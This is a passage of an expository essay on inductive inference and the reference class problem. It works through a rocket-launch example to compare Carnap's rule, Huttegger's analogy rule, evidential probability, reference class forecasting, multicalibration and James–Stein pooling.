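Statistical models also contain assumptions that are not strictly true. Reiss borrows an example from the statistician David Freedman, in which probation officers issue citations in 17 of 100 cases. If the cases are independent, the citation rate has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. If instead the chance of a citation is 0.50 just after another citation and 0.10 otherwise, the standard error is 5.8 points. The second model may be more realistic, but it is still an idealisation. The engineer also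 idealises when she treats flights as independent, since the builder usually changes something after a failure.

Norton holds that a false claim cannot support an inference. In his responses he discusses the physicist George Stoney, who suggested in 1871 that the lines in hydrogen's spectrum arise like the harmonics of a violin string. They do not, so the analogy gave no support, however reasonable it looked. For Curie's crystals, Norton relies on a weakened version of Haüy's principle that he takes to be true. Requiring truth is a sound way to judge an inference afterwards, but a forecaster has to decide beforehand, when she can rarely know that an assumption is exactly true. She has to ask whether it is close enough for her purpose. How close it comes to the truth is a matter of fact, but her purpose determines which errors matter, and to that extent Reiss is right.

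Reiss also argues that ethical norms matter, because the evidence people should demand before accepting a claim depends on the harm a mistake would do. According to Reiss, Norton answers by separating a scientist's report of what the evidence supports from the decision about how to act on it. This separation is adequate for launch (b), because how bad a crash would be affects how low the failure probability should be before anyone launches, but not the probability itself.

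Reiss's point about method is harder to answer. A classical statistician needs to know why the experimenter stopped at 100 observations, but a Bayesian does not, so they can reach different conclusions from the same data. The engineer cannot use facts about the subject to decide which school to follow.

### Carnap's rule and similarity

Norton gives no formula for how far a shared feature should move a prediction. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent much of his last thirty years on formulas for predicting new cases from old ones. His mature rule gives the probability that the next observation will be of kind i as

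(n_i + λγ_i) / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of observations so far, and n_i is the number of kind i. The probability of kind i before any observations is γ_i, and λ is the number of observations these starting probabilities count as. With two kinds, starting probabilities of 1/2 and λ = 2, ten successes in ten flights give a probability of 11/12 that the next flight succeeds, which is Laplace's answer.

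The rule has no term for similarity between kinds. To apply it to both rockets, we can sort launches into four kinds: old rocket succeeds, old rocket fails, redesigned rocket succeeds, redesigned rocket fails. We give each a starting probability of 1/4 and set λ to 4. After ten successes of the old rocket, the probability that the next launch is another such success is 11/14, and each of the other kinds has probability 1/14. So if the next launch is of the redesigned rocket, success and failure are equally probable, as they were before the ten flights, and they would still be equally probable after a thousand successes of the old rocket. Other values of λ and γ_i can change the redesigned rocket's starting probability of success, but flights of the old rocket would still not change it.

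*The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger, 2016) traces this to an assumption called Johnson's sufficientness postulate, which requires the probability of each kind to depend only on that kind's count and the total number of observations. The philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped the postulate and averaged several of Carnap's rules, so that one result on a wheel of fortune can raise the probability of neighbouring results. But because Skyrms kept exchangeability, this influence fades as observations accumulate.

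### Partial exchangeability

De Finetti used partial exchangeability to deal with similarity. The engineer may reorder results within each rocket's record, but may not swap them between the two. In a series without end for each rocket, the probability of a particular record with s₁ successes and f₁ failures for the old rocket, and s₂ and f₂ for the redesigned one, is then

∫∫ θ₁^s₁ (1−θ₁)^f₁ × θ₂^s₂ (1−θ₂)^f₂ × p(θ₁, θ₂) dθ₁ dθ₂

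Each rocket has its own unknown rate, and a joint prior connects the two. If the prior makes the rates independent, the old flights give no information about the redesigned rocket. If it makes them certain to be equal, all the launches are exchangeable.

For a case in between, suppose again that each rocket's rate is either 0.70 or 0.95, with equal probability, and that the engineer sees an 80% chance that the two rates are the same. Before any flights, the redesigned rocket has a 0.825 probability of success. After the old rocket's ten successes, the probability that the old rate is 0.95 is 0.955, as in the earlier calculation. The probability that the redesigned rocket also has the higher rate is

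0.8 × 0.955 + 0.2 × 0.045 = 0.773

and its predictive probability of success is 0.773 × 0.95 + 0.227 × 0.70, or 0.89. If the old rocket went on succeeding for ever, this figure would never exceed 0.90, because there would still be a 20% chance that the redesign had changed the rate. Almost everything therefore depends on the figure of 80%, and the engineer can support it only with facts about what such redesigns do.

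The old record has little influence on predictions for the redesigned rocket once it has its own record. After the redesigned rocket has had ten successes, the predicted probability that its next flight succeeds is 0.947 with the old flights included and 0.939 without them.

### Huttegger's analogy rule

Huttegger wanted a rule under which one type keeps its influence on another, and derived it from assumptions about observations, as Carnap's rule can be. For two types, the assumptions are roughly these:

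- Every finite sequence of types and outcomes has a probability above zero.
- The probability of an outcome for one type depends only on how often that outcome has occurred in each type and on the number of observations of each type.
- Two successive results of the same type can change places without affecting the probability. If one result of the other type comes between them, this need hold only when that result differs from both.
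- Knowing which types come later tells us nothing about the next outcome.
- Results within a type are not independent, so there is something to learn from them.

The assumption about later types does not always hold for rockets. If the builder will return to the old design only after the new one fails, news that the old design will fly next month is evidence that this month's launch failed.

When there are at least three possible outcomes, such as success, partial failure and total failure, these assumptions lead to a rule much like Carnap's. With only success and failure the proof needs a further assumption, for example that the probabilities add in the usual way. For the redesigned rocket the rule is then

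P(success) = (s_new + β × s_old + α_s) / (N_new + β × N_old + α_s + α_f)

where s stands for successes, N for flights, and α_s and α_f for the prior counts of success and failure. The number β is the weight of one old flight relative to one new flight. Let both prior counts be 1. After the ten old successes, the first flight of the redesigned rocket has a 0.50 probability of success if β is 0, 0.86 if β is 0.5, and 0.92 if β is 1.

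The engineer can find her own β by asking how much a single success of the old rocket would raise her probability that the redesigned one will succeed. If the probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, β is 0.5, since (0.5 + 1) / (0.5 + 2) = 0.60.

With a constant β, the old rocket's record can still distort predictions for the redesigned one after many flights. Suppose each rocket flies 1,000 times, the old one with no failures and the redesigned one with 300. With β at 0.5, the rule gives the redesigned rocket a 0.80 probability of success on its next flight, although it has succeeded on only 70% of its own flights. Huttegger defends this for types with a lasting dependence, and suggests that electrical conductivity in different metals may be such a case, because it presumably has a common underlying cause. This is hard to defend for rockets, so the engineer should use a constant β only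 for the first few flights.

Neither de Finetti's theorem nor Huttegger's determines how similar the two rockets are. De Finetti regarded partial exchangeability as a personal judgement that draws on knowledge of the situation, and required only that people's predictions be consistent with it. Norton is stricter and requires the fact behind the judgement to be true. An engineer who set β at 0.9 without evidence about redesigns would satisfy de Finetti but not Norton.

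### A procedure for launch (b)

The engineer can list what the redesign keeps and what it changes, write down for each item the claim that would make it relevant, and check that claim against past cases. Suppose the redesigned rocket keeps its builder and first-stage engines, has slightly refined guidance software and a new upper-stage engine, carries a heavier load and wears new paint. Suppose also that eight of the twenty other rocket versions had a new upper-stage engine on their first launch, and that four of those eight failed, against two of the other twelve. (These details are fictitious, but the builders' record in the table is the FAA's count for 1980 to 2002.)

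| Item | Claim to check | What past cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Same builder | Experienced builders fail less often on early launches | 5 failures in 18 attempts, against 8 in 11 for builders with no earlier success |
| Same first-stage engines, heavier load | The engines work as well under the new load | Ten successes, all with lighter loads |
| Refined guidance software | A small refinement leaves the old flights relevant | The FAA's draft guidance accepts this, but the ten flights did not test it |
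| New upper-stage engine | A new engine makes failure more likely | 4 failures in 8 first launches, against 2 in 12 |
| New paint | Colour affects failure | No known case and no known mechanism |

The evidence that builders' experience matters is fairly good. If it made no difference, the inexperienced builders would have had eight or more of the thirteen failures only about 2% of the time. The evidence that the new engine matters is weaker. If it made no difference, at least four of the six failures would still fall among the eight new-engine rockets about 14% of the time. The engineer can seldom tell from twenty launches whether a single change matters, and so also needs ground tests and an understanding of how engines fail.

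A part that stays the same can still behave differently in a new rocket. The ten flights support a prediction about the first-stage engines only at loads like those the engines have already carried, so the engineer should check whether the heavier load exceeds that range. The old flights provide no direct evidence about the new upper-stage engine. To predict how it will perform, she can use the eight first launches with new engines, or all twenty if a new engine makes no difference.

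## Choosing the reference class

Four of the eight first launches with a new upper-stage engine succeeded, so an engineer who uses those eight to predict launch (b) will give it a 0.50 probability of success. The engineer would get 0.70 from all twenty first launches and 1.00 from the builder's own ten flights. These are plain frequencies, without Laplace's correction. Any of the three groups could serve as the reference class, the set of cases whose observed frequency becomes the probability for the new case. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

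The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), using the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. An insurer who wants the probability that Smith will live to sixty-one can look up Englishmen, consumptives or people of fifty, and will find a different death rate for each. Smith also has countless other attributes, many of them relevant to how long he will live. For a frequentist such as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who discussed the problem in 1949, a single event, such as a launch, has no probability until someone assigns it to a series.

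### Hájek's argument that the problem is general

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide a decision, although many philosophers have treated it as a difficulty for frequentists alone. The classical account applies the principle of indifference, whose answers depend on how one lists the possibilities. On Carnap's logical account, the answer depends on the language used to describe the evidence. Philosophers who define probability as the physical tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce an outcome have to decide which features of launch (b) a repetition would keep, because "a launch by this builder" and "a first launch with a new engine" may have different tendencies.

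Strictly subjective Bayesians avoid the problem, since they accept 0.50, 0.70 or almost any other figure for launch (b). Hájek objects that their account leaves unclear why anyone should act on the resulting probabilities. Many Bayesians therefore add constraints, such as requiring beliefs to match known frequencies. But an engineer who accepts this constraint knows several frequencies that apply to launch (b) and has to choose which one to match.

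Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what *the* probability of success is when each reference class gives a different number. He thinks we can dissolve it by treating all probabilities as conditional. Launch (b) has one probability of success given that it is a first launch and another given that it has a new engine, and these are as compatible as a town's distances from two different cities. He concedes that this leaves the epistemological problem of which probability the engineer should rely on when she decides whether to launch.

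The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, is less pessimistic. He thinks that those who consider the problem fatal to any objective use of frequencies have usually only described it, and that Hájek's own doubts rest on peculiarities of Reichenbach's theory. If Thorn is right, better rules for choosing a class could at least partly solve the epistemological problem.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

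Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. To judge whether a neighbour's dachshund has fleas, we should use the flea rate among dachshunds if we know it, and the rate among all dogs if we don't.

Ignoring a narrower reference class can do harm. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the club, to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, and few of its members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so whether Franklin was wearing one was much better evidence than his race.

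The rule also makes predictions more accurate when the frequencies are known. Thorn defends it in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* with a result about proper scoring rules, which score forecasts in a way that rewards people for stating the probabilities they believe. One example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. The engineer would have scored 0.21 if she had given all twenty first launches a probability of 0.70, and 0.18 if she had given 0.50 to the eight with new engines and 0.83 to the other twelve, ten of which succeeded.

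This comparison makes the narrow classes look more accurate than they are, because it tests the frequencies on the same launches that produced them. If the true success rate with new engines is r, the frequency observed in n launches has an average squared error of r(1−r)/n. For a rate of 0.50 and eight launches that is 0.031, or a typical error of 0.18. If the engineer knew the overall success rate of first launches exactly, the eight launches would give her better predictions of future launches on average only when the true rate with new engines differed from the overall rate by more than about 0.18. With 100 launches in the narrow class, a difference of 0.05 would be enough.

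Reichenbach's rule therefore does not settle the trade-off implied by the word "reliable". Venn had already noticed that the only reason to stop narrowing the class is practical. If we kept adding attributes, we would end with a class containing only John Smith, in which the frequency of survival is either 0 or 1 and nobody yet knows which.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the frequency. This describes well what a forecaster wants, but Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can check every possible division with finite data.

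Some narrow classes are also worthless because of how they are put together. Thorn gives the example of a class made up of one living dachshund, Flint, and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. Almost none of its members reached twelve, but we can't infer anything from that about how long Flint will live. Most theorists exclude such classes by requiring natural properties, much as Quine excluded "grue", so they need the background facts that Norton asks for.

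The rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. In another of Thorn's examples, 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and Flint is both. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such cases and collecting data on the overlap. For launch (b), the overlap between "flights by this builder" and "first launches" contains only one past case, the successful first flight of the old rocket, and the engineer can't collect more data before she has to decide.

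### Rules for frequencies known only roughly

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng developed rules that use intervals instead of single frequencies. Kyburg and Teng (2009), in *Evidential Probability*, start from the idea that the probability of an event should reflect frequencies in the world and depend on everything we know about the event. They say that two intervals conflict if neither lies inside the other. Their main rules are:

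- If a narrower class and a broader one have conflicting intervals, use the narrower class.
- If one of the two intervals lies inside the other, use the shorter interval, even if it belongs to the broader class.
- If neither class contains the other, report the shortest interval that covers both of theirs.

For first launches, 14 successes in 20 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.88, which is roughly the range of success rates that fit the record. For the eight first launches with new engines, the interval is 0.16 to 0.84. These intervals conflict because 0.88 lies outside the second, so the engineer should use 0.16 to 0.84. The builder's ten successes give 0.69 to 1.00. The class of the builder's launches neither contains the new-engine class nor lies within it, so the final interval is 0.16 to 1.00, which rules out only success rates below 0.16.

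Under these rules, a small change in the data can also produce an odd result. Suppose two more of the rockets without new engines had failed, so that 12 of the 20 first launches succeeded. The interval for first launches would then be 0.36 to 0.81, which lies inside the interval for new engines, and the engineer would have to switch to the broader class. Before she takes the builder's own flights into account, the two extra failures would have raised the lower end of her interval from 0.16 to 0.36.

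In Thorn's main counterexample, 51% of all the balls in the urns made by a company are red. We want the probability that a particular ball in one of these urns, which holds 100 balls, is red. We then learn that 49 of the 100 are white, so the proportion of red balls in that urn is between 0 and 0.51. Under Kyburg's rules the probability stays at 0.51, because 0.51 lies within that interval. But 0.51 would be right only if all the other 51 balls were red.

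Thorn concludes in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies* that even slight information about a narrower class should stop us from simply adopting the broader class's frequency. The broader class can still help us estimate the narrower class's frequency. We consider every possible group of 100 balls from the company's urns, discard the groups with more than 51 red balls, and average the share of red in the rest, which gives about 0.47.

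The weakness of this method is that it treats the narrow class as if its members were picked at random. Suppose that 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers, and that their share of its ten-member command unit is either 20% or 70%. Very few random groups of ten would contain seven such officers, so the method gives odds of 156 to 1 in favour of 20%, and a member of the unit has a 0.203 probability of being a non-commissioned officer. But people distinguish command units from other groups because their members are unusual. For the same reason, smoking rates vary far more across the age and income groups that researchers study than they would across random groups.

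Thorn accepts that the method goes wrong when our information about the narrow class comes from a sample. He therefore adds a second method, which gives the sample more influence as it grows. In his example, about 20% of ten million Bavarian voters chose the Social Democrats, but 40% of a sample of voters from Nuremberg did. The expected share for Nuremberg lies between 0.386 and 0.399 with a sample of 1,000, and between 0.357 and 0.394 with a sample of 100. The broad class can matter much more when data are few. For example, if half of a population of 100 have some property, and neither of two people sampled from a group of ten has it, the expected share in that group lies between 0.18 and 0.35.

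A Bayesian critic of Thorn recommends a different prior for the narrow class, based on how much the subgroups people use in practice differ from the larger group. For launch (b), the engineer would look up how much the success rates of groups such as "new engine" or "new builder" usually differ from the overall rate for first launches. Her answer should stay near 0.70 if the differences are usually small and move towards 0.50 if they are large. This seems the most sensible of the proposals, and it resembles partial pooling, which avoids choosing a single class. But it requires records of many comparable subgroups, which the engineer may not have.

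### The gatecrasher case

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented a case in 1977 about people who attend a rodeo without paying. Roth and Tolbert discuss Renée Bolinger's version, in which only 10 of the 1,000 people at the rodeo paid. Nine of the 10 scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether the reference class is everyone at the rodeo, the scouts or the Canadians.

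The counts prove that Alfred paid. If he hadn't, the nine scouts and the two Canadians who paid would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. None of the three frequencies gives this answer, because each leaves out some of the counts. So before choosing a reference class, it is worth checking whether the facts together settle the case.

If 20 people paid instead of 10, the counts are compatible with either answer, and the conflict is real. The probability that Alfred paid is now 2% if we treat him as someone at the rodeo, 90% if we treat him as a scout and 67% if we treat him as a Canadian. Kyburg and Teng would set aside the 2%, because the other two classes are narrower, and report an interval from 67% to 90%.

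Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, proposes a way to get a single number. We form every pair of one scout and one Canadian, and keep only the pairs in which both paid or neither did. There are 9 × 2 = 18 pairs in which both paid and 1 × 1 = 1 in which neither did. Alfred paired with himself must be one of these 19, so the probability that he paid is 18/19, or 0.95. In general, if the frequencies in the two classes are r₁ and r₂, the answer is

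r₁r₂ / [r₁r₂ + (1−r₁)(1−r₂)]

Thorn argues that this method gives the right results. Frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.5, a class with a frequency of 0.5 has no effect, and two frequencies above 0.5 reinforce each other. According to *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (2013), Kyburg once accepted a similar method of pairing but came to think that a covering interval was the strongest answer anyone could justify.

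The formula is seriously flawed because it always treats 0.5 as neutral, whatever the frequency in the wider population. Suppose 2% of all spectators paid, and 10% did in each of two overlapping classes. Membership of either class makes payment more likely than usual, yet the formula gives someone in both a 1.2% probability of having paid.

Bayes' theorem takes the wider population into account. The odds that a random spectator paid are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The odds for a scout are 9 to 1, which is 441 times higher. For a Canadian they are 2 to 1, or 98 times higher. If being a scout and being Canadian are independent among those who paid, and also among those who did not, we can multiply these factors:

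1/49 × 441 × 98 = 882

The odds that Alfred paid are then 882 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

The scouts and Canadians total only thirteen, counting Alfred twice, which is far too few to support such a figure. Only one scout and one Canadian failed to pay. If Alfred did not pay, he is both of them. The calculation puts the chance of this coincidence at 1 in 980, on the assumption that nationality and scouting are unrelated among the non-payers. But perhaps a scout leader bought tickets for the local troop and forgot a visitor from Canada. Nobody can test the assumption, because there are no other Canadian scouts to check.

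The figure is also very sensitive to the counts. If one more scout and one more Canadian had not paid, with the total still at 20, the odds would fall from 882:1 to 98:1. If nationality makes no difference once we know someone is a scout, the odds are only 9:1. It is reasonable to think Alfred probably paid, but we can't tell from the data whether the probability is 90% or 99.9%.

### Reference class forecasting

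People who plan large projects have turned the choice of a class into a routine. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people who forecast from the details of their own plans tend to be too optimistic, and that they should start from the results of similar projects. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed this advice into reference class forecasting, which has three steps:

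1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one.
2. Find the distribution of the outcome of interest in that class, such as how far each project's cost exceeded its estimate.
3. Use this distribution to correct the estimate for the new project.

In guidance for the British transport ministry in 2004, Flyvbjerg, Carsten Glenting and Arne Rønnest recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. In an early application, to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, these additions raised the base estimate of £255 million to £357 million and £400 million. A modified scheme opened in 2014 and cost roughly twice the higher figure. That result doesn't refute the method, because one project in five should exceed an 80% limit, but the limit doesn't predict how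 large the excess will be.

Comparisons over many projects provide better evidence. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method against common alternatives on real project data and found it the most accurate for both cost and duration. The method also helps in practice, because planners find it harder to dismiss a record of past overruns than a colleague's doubts.

Peter Love and other critics object to how Flyvbjerg measures overruns. If we compare the final cost with a very early estimate, the difference includes deliberate changes, such as extra stations, as well as forecasting errors. Using a later estimate gives smaller overruns, so two analysts can recommend different corrections from the same projects.

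The first step also doesn't determine whether the engineer should compare launch (b) with twenty first launches or with eight, and people with an interest in the result can choose the class that suits them. Some forecasters therefore argue that in difficult fields the outside record is useful only together with an understanding of causes. A good causal model can sometimes replace the class. Höltgen's example is weather simulations, which may never receive the same measurements twice but can still produce well-calibrated forecasts of rain.

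### Using disagreement between models

An insurer or a hospital makes thousands of predictions, usually with a statistical model. Training the model amounts to grouping similar cases automatically, so the reference class problem remains. Equally accurate neural networks, for instance, often give different predictions for the same person. Roth and Tolbert argue, however, that with enough data, two models cannot keep fitting the data equally well while disagreeing about large numbers of people.

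They build on two results from computer science. The first is that a single model can match the observed frequencies in many overlapping classes at once, which is called multicalibration. The forecaster looks for a class in which the model's average prediction differs from the observed frequency, corrects the predictions for that class, and repeats. Each correction makes the model more accurate overall, so the process must end.

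The other result uses the disagreement between two models to find a reference class that nobody had thought to check. Suppose two models have each given success probabilities for the same 1,000 launches, and both match the observed frequencies in every class examined so far. For 100 of the launches, the first model gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.60. Those 100 launches form a new reference class, and at least one model's probability must differ from the share that succeeded by 0.15 or more.

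If 70 of the 100 succeeded, the forecaster lowers the first model's predictions for this class by 0.20 and raises the second's by 0.10. The models now agree on these launches, and the average squared error on them falls by 0.04 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. The forecaster then looks for another group of cases in which one model's predictions are well above the other's. Each correction reduces an error that can't fall below zero, so the two models must eventually agree on nearly all cases.

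The amount of data this requires depends mainly on how closely we want the models to agree. It does not depend on how complicated they are or how much information they use about each case. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases and 800 rounds of correction would bring two fairly accurate models to within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so it indicates only the rough scale. A hospital could collect that many cases, but 34,000 is several times the number of orbital launches in history.

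Two models can also agree and both be wrong. For example, both might predict 0.70 for every first launch and leave out a real difference between old and new engines. The procedure improves models where they disagree, so it can't reveal a mistake they share.

Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a single case. If one model gives launch (b) a 0.50 chance of success and another gives it 0.70, neither a success nor a failure would show which model was right. Even after the procedure, launch (b) might belong to the 5% of cases on which the models still differ. Error bars have a similar limit, since no useful method can guarantee its stated accuracy for each individual case without further assumptions.

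### Höltgen's argument that there is no problem

Höltgen denies that the reference class problem is a problem. He holds that every probability comes from a prediction method, which consists of a choice of facts about the case and a way of turning them into a number. On this view, launch (b) has no true probability for the engineer to discover, so different methods can be expected to give different numbers. She should choose a method that is likely to be calibrated, with an average error near zero, on the set of cases that matters to her.

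Höltgen goes further than Hájek's proposal to treat all probabilities as conditional, pointing out that choosing a reference class does not by itself determine a probability. Two insurers may both classify John Smith as a consumptive Englishman of fifty and still use different mortality tables.

Höltgen applies the same view to the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. The statistician Philip Dawid asked whether she was right to treat this as her own risk. Höltgen answers that she was right, provided she understood that the figure depended on a model, as he thinks every probability does.

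Choosing by purpose works well for someone with many cases. An insurer who covers every first launch at the same price can use 0.70 for all of them, because 30% will fail if past frequencies continue. An insurer who covers only rockets with new engines would lose money using 0.70, because half of those launches would fail. The two insurers have good reasons to use different classes, and neither is wrong about the "real" probability of launch (b).

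Höltgen recognises, though, that calibration cannot be the only standard. Over the twenty past launches, a forecaster who always says 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 0.50 for launches with a new engine and 0.83 for the rest. The second forecaster's predictions are more useful because they let people treat risky launches differently. But to prefer them for future launches, we have to judge whether the difference between the groups will last, which brings back the trade-off between narrow classes and reliable statistics.

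Höltgen's argument is therefore convincing against the metaphysical problem, but for the epistemological one it mostly replaces the question "which class?" with "calibrated on which cases?" The engineer with one redesigned rocket has no large set of similar decisions over which her errors could balance out. Höltgen accepts that hoping for calibration on a few grave decisions assumes too much. He still thinks a good past record gives some reason to trust a method in a single case, and he suggests being more cautious when the stakes are high. For launch (b), that could mean launching only if the risk is worth taking at both 0.50 and 0.70.

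## Calculating with partly similar cases

An engineer who can't decide between 0.50 and 0.70 for launch (b) can use a weighted average of the two frequencies, because rockets with new upper-stage engines may be riskier than other new rockets but have a lot in common with them. Statisticians call this partial pooling. They estimate each group partly from its own cases and partly from the other groups, and they calculate the weights from the data and from how much the groups differ.

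### The normal hierarchical model

Partial pooling usually relies on a hierarchical model, which has two levels of variation. At the lower level, chance makes the observed average of group j, y_j, differ from its true average, θ_j. The typical size of this error is the standard error σ_j, which is smaller for larger groups. At the upper level, the true averages vary around an overall mean μ (mu) with a standard deviation τ (tau). In the normal version, both levels follow bell curves:

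y_j ~ N(θ_j, σ_j²)

θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The model is a case of partial exchangeability in which the groups are also exchangeable with one another.

Suppose for now that the forecaster knows μ and τ. The second line is then her prior for θ_j, and the first line gives the likelihood. Multiplying the two curves produces another bell curve, which peaks where the pull of the data balances the pull of the overall mean:

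(y_j − θ_j) / σ_j² = (θ_j − μ) / τ²

Solving for θ_j gives the pooling formula:

estimate of θ_j = (y_j/σ_j² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ_j² + 1/τ²)

The group's own average therefore has a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ_j²), and the overall mean has the rest. If τ is 0, the groups are one population and every group gets the same estimate, as in the random treatment. If τ is very large, the groups are effectively unrelated, and each estimate depends only on the group's own data.

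For the eight launches with new engines, the observed frequency is 0.50 and the standard error is about 0.18. If we take 0.70 as the overall mean, the pooled estimate is 0.69 when τ is 0.05, 0.62 when τ is 0.15 and 0.55 when τ is 0.30.

*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) describes a normal prior as equivalent to a number of extra data points, much like the counts in a Beta distribution. With τ at 0.15, the overall mean has about as much weight as 11 launches, compared with the 8 real ones.

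### Stein's result

Forecasters rarely know τ, but they can estimate it when they have several groups. If the observed averages vary more than their standard errors would explain, the excess is an estimate of how much the true averages vary. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that, with three or more groups, estimates pooled in this way can have a lower total expected squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true averages are.

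Take k independent, normally distributed measurements of k different quantities, scaled so that each has a standard error of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, and the expected total squared error is then k. In 1961 Stein and his student Willard James proposed multiplying every measurement by

1 − (k − 2)/S

where S is the sum of the squared measurements. They proved that if k is at least 3, this lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. The reason is that errors spread measurements out. On average, S exceeds the sum of the squared true values by k, so the measurements are collectively too far from zero. A similar formula, with k − 3 in place of k − 2, moves them towards their own average instead, and needs at least four quantities.

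The gain depends on how similar the quantities are. If all the true values are zero, the expected error falls from k to 2. If they are far apart, S is large and the formula hardly changes the measurements.

The theorem covers only the total error, so an unusual case can get a worse estimate. A textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, reports a simulation with ten quantities, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4.00. Over 1,000 repetitions, the method reduced the average total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but almost doubled the error for the tenth quantity, from 1.08 to 2.04.

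The theorem also does not require the quantities to have anything in common. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss a well-known example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to a set of baseball batting averages. Pooling still lowers the expected total error. But if 40% of the sampled cars are foreign, pooling moves that share down towards the average of about 27%, and if we record the 60% that are domestic instead, it moves that share down too. The two estimates contradict each other because they add up to less than 100%. Vassend and colleagues conclude that the decision to pool unrelated quantities depends on whether one cares about the total error or about each quantity separately. They also show that a Bayesian who believes the quantities are unrelated has no reason to pool them.

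The engineer cares about one launch, so a guarantee about total error is of little use to her. She should pool only if she has reason to think the groups are similar.

### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tested the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of attempts that produced a hit) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente because he was an exceptionally good hitter, which made it a harder test of pooling. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 attempts in either of two weeks.

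The pooled estimates gave a weight of 0.21 to a player's own record and 0.79 to the average of all 18. On a transformed scale that makes the chance errors about equal, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own averages and 5.01 for the pooled estimates. The pooled estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson, for example, began with 0.178, had a pooled estimate of 0.244 and went on to hit 0.316. Clemente, one of the three exceptions, began with 0.400, had a pooled estimate of 0.290 and went on to hit 0.346.

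Most of this improvement came from using the group average. On the ordinary scale, the pooled estimates had 28% of the squared error of the players' own averages. Predicting the group average of 0.265 for all 18 players would have given 32% of that error. After 45 attempts, chance gives a typical error of 0.066 in a player's average, about twice the estimated spread in the players' true ability, so individual records were weak evidence of ability.

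A larger test gave a similar result. Brown's *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008) used the first three months of the 2005 season to predict 567 players' averages for the rest of it. The players' own early averages predicted worse than the overall mean of 0.240, while the best pooling method reduced the squared error by about 40% relative to that mean. But the 567 included pitchers, whom teams do not select for their batting and who averaged 0.153, against 0.255 for everyone else. When Brown analyzed pitchers and other players separately, the better pooling methods did about as well as predicting each group's mean.

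Pooling also matters when groups differ in size. Efron and Morris applied it to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate had 29% more cases than expected, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Pooling lowered its estimate to 3.5%, which moved it from first place to twelfth. The city in second place had 21% more cases than expected and a standard error of only 4 points, so pooling lowered its estimate only slightly, to 19%.

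There are two ways to protect unusual cases such as Clemente. One is to limit how far pooling can move an estimate. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's prediction would be 0.334, and only about a tenth of the benefit of pooling across the 18 players would be lost. The other is to replace the bell curve for the true values with a more flexible one, which requires data on far more groups. In *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, Efron (2023) compares the two curves on 6,033 genes tested for a link with prostate cancer. For a gene with a measured effect of 4, the James–Stein formula, which uses the bell curve, gives an estimate of 0.90. The flexible curve gives 2.56 because it allows for a large majority of genes with almost no effect and a few with large ones.

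### Eight coaching experiments

In 1981 the statistician Donald Rubin analysed randomised experiments at eight New Jersey high schools. Each school had tested a coaching programme for the SAT, a college admission test scored from 200 to 800. The schools ran their programmes in their own ways, but *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) notes that there was no prior reason to expect any programme to be more effective than another, or any two to be especially alike. The table shows each school's measured effect in points and the pooling formula's estimates for two values of τ, with μ estimated from the data each time.

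| School | Measured effect | Standard error | Pooled, τ = 5 | Pooled, τ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 9.9 | 18.2 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 9.9 | 15.0 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8.1 | 9.8 |

If τ is 0, the estimate for every school is 7.7. If τ is 5, schools A and G get the same estimate, although A's measured effect was 10 points higher, because A's result was much less precise.

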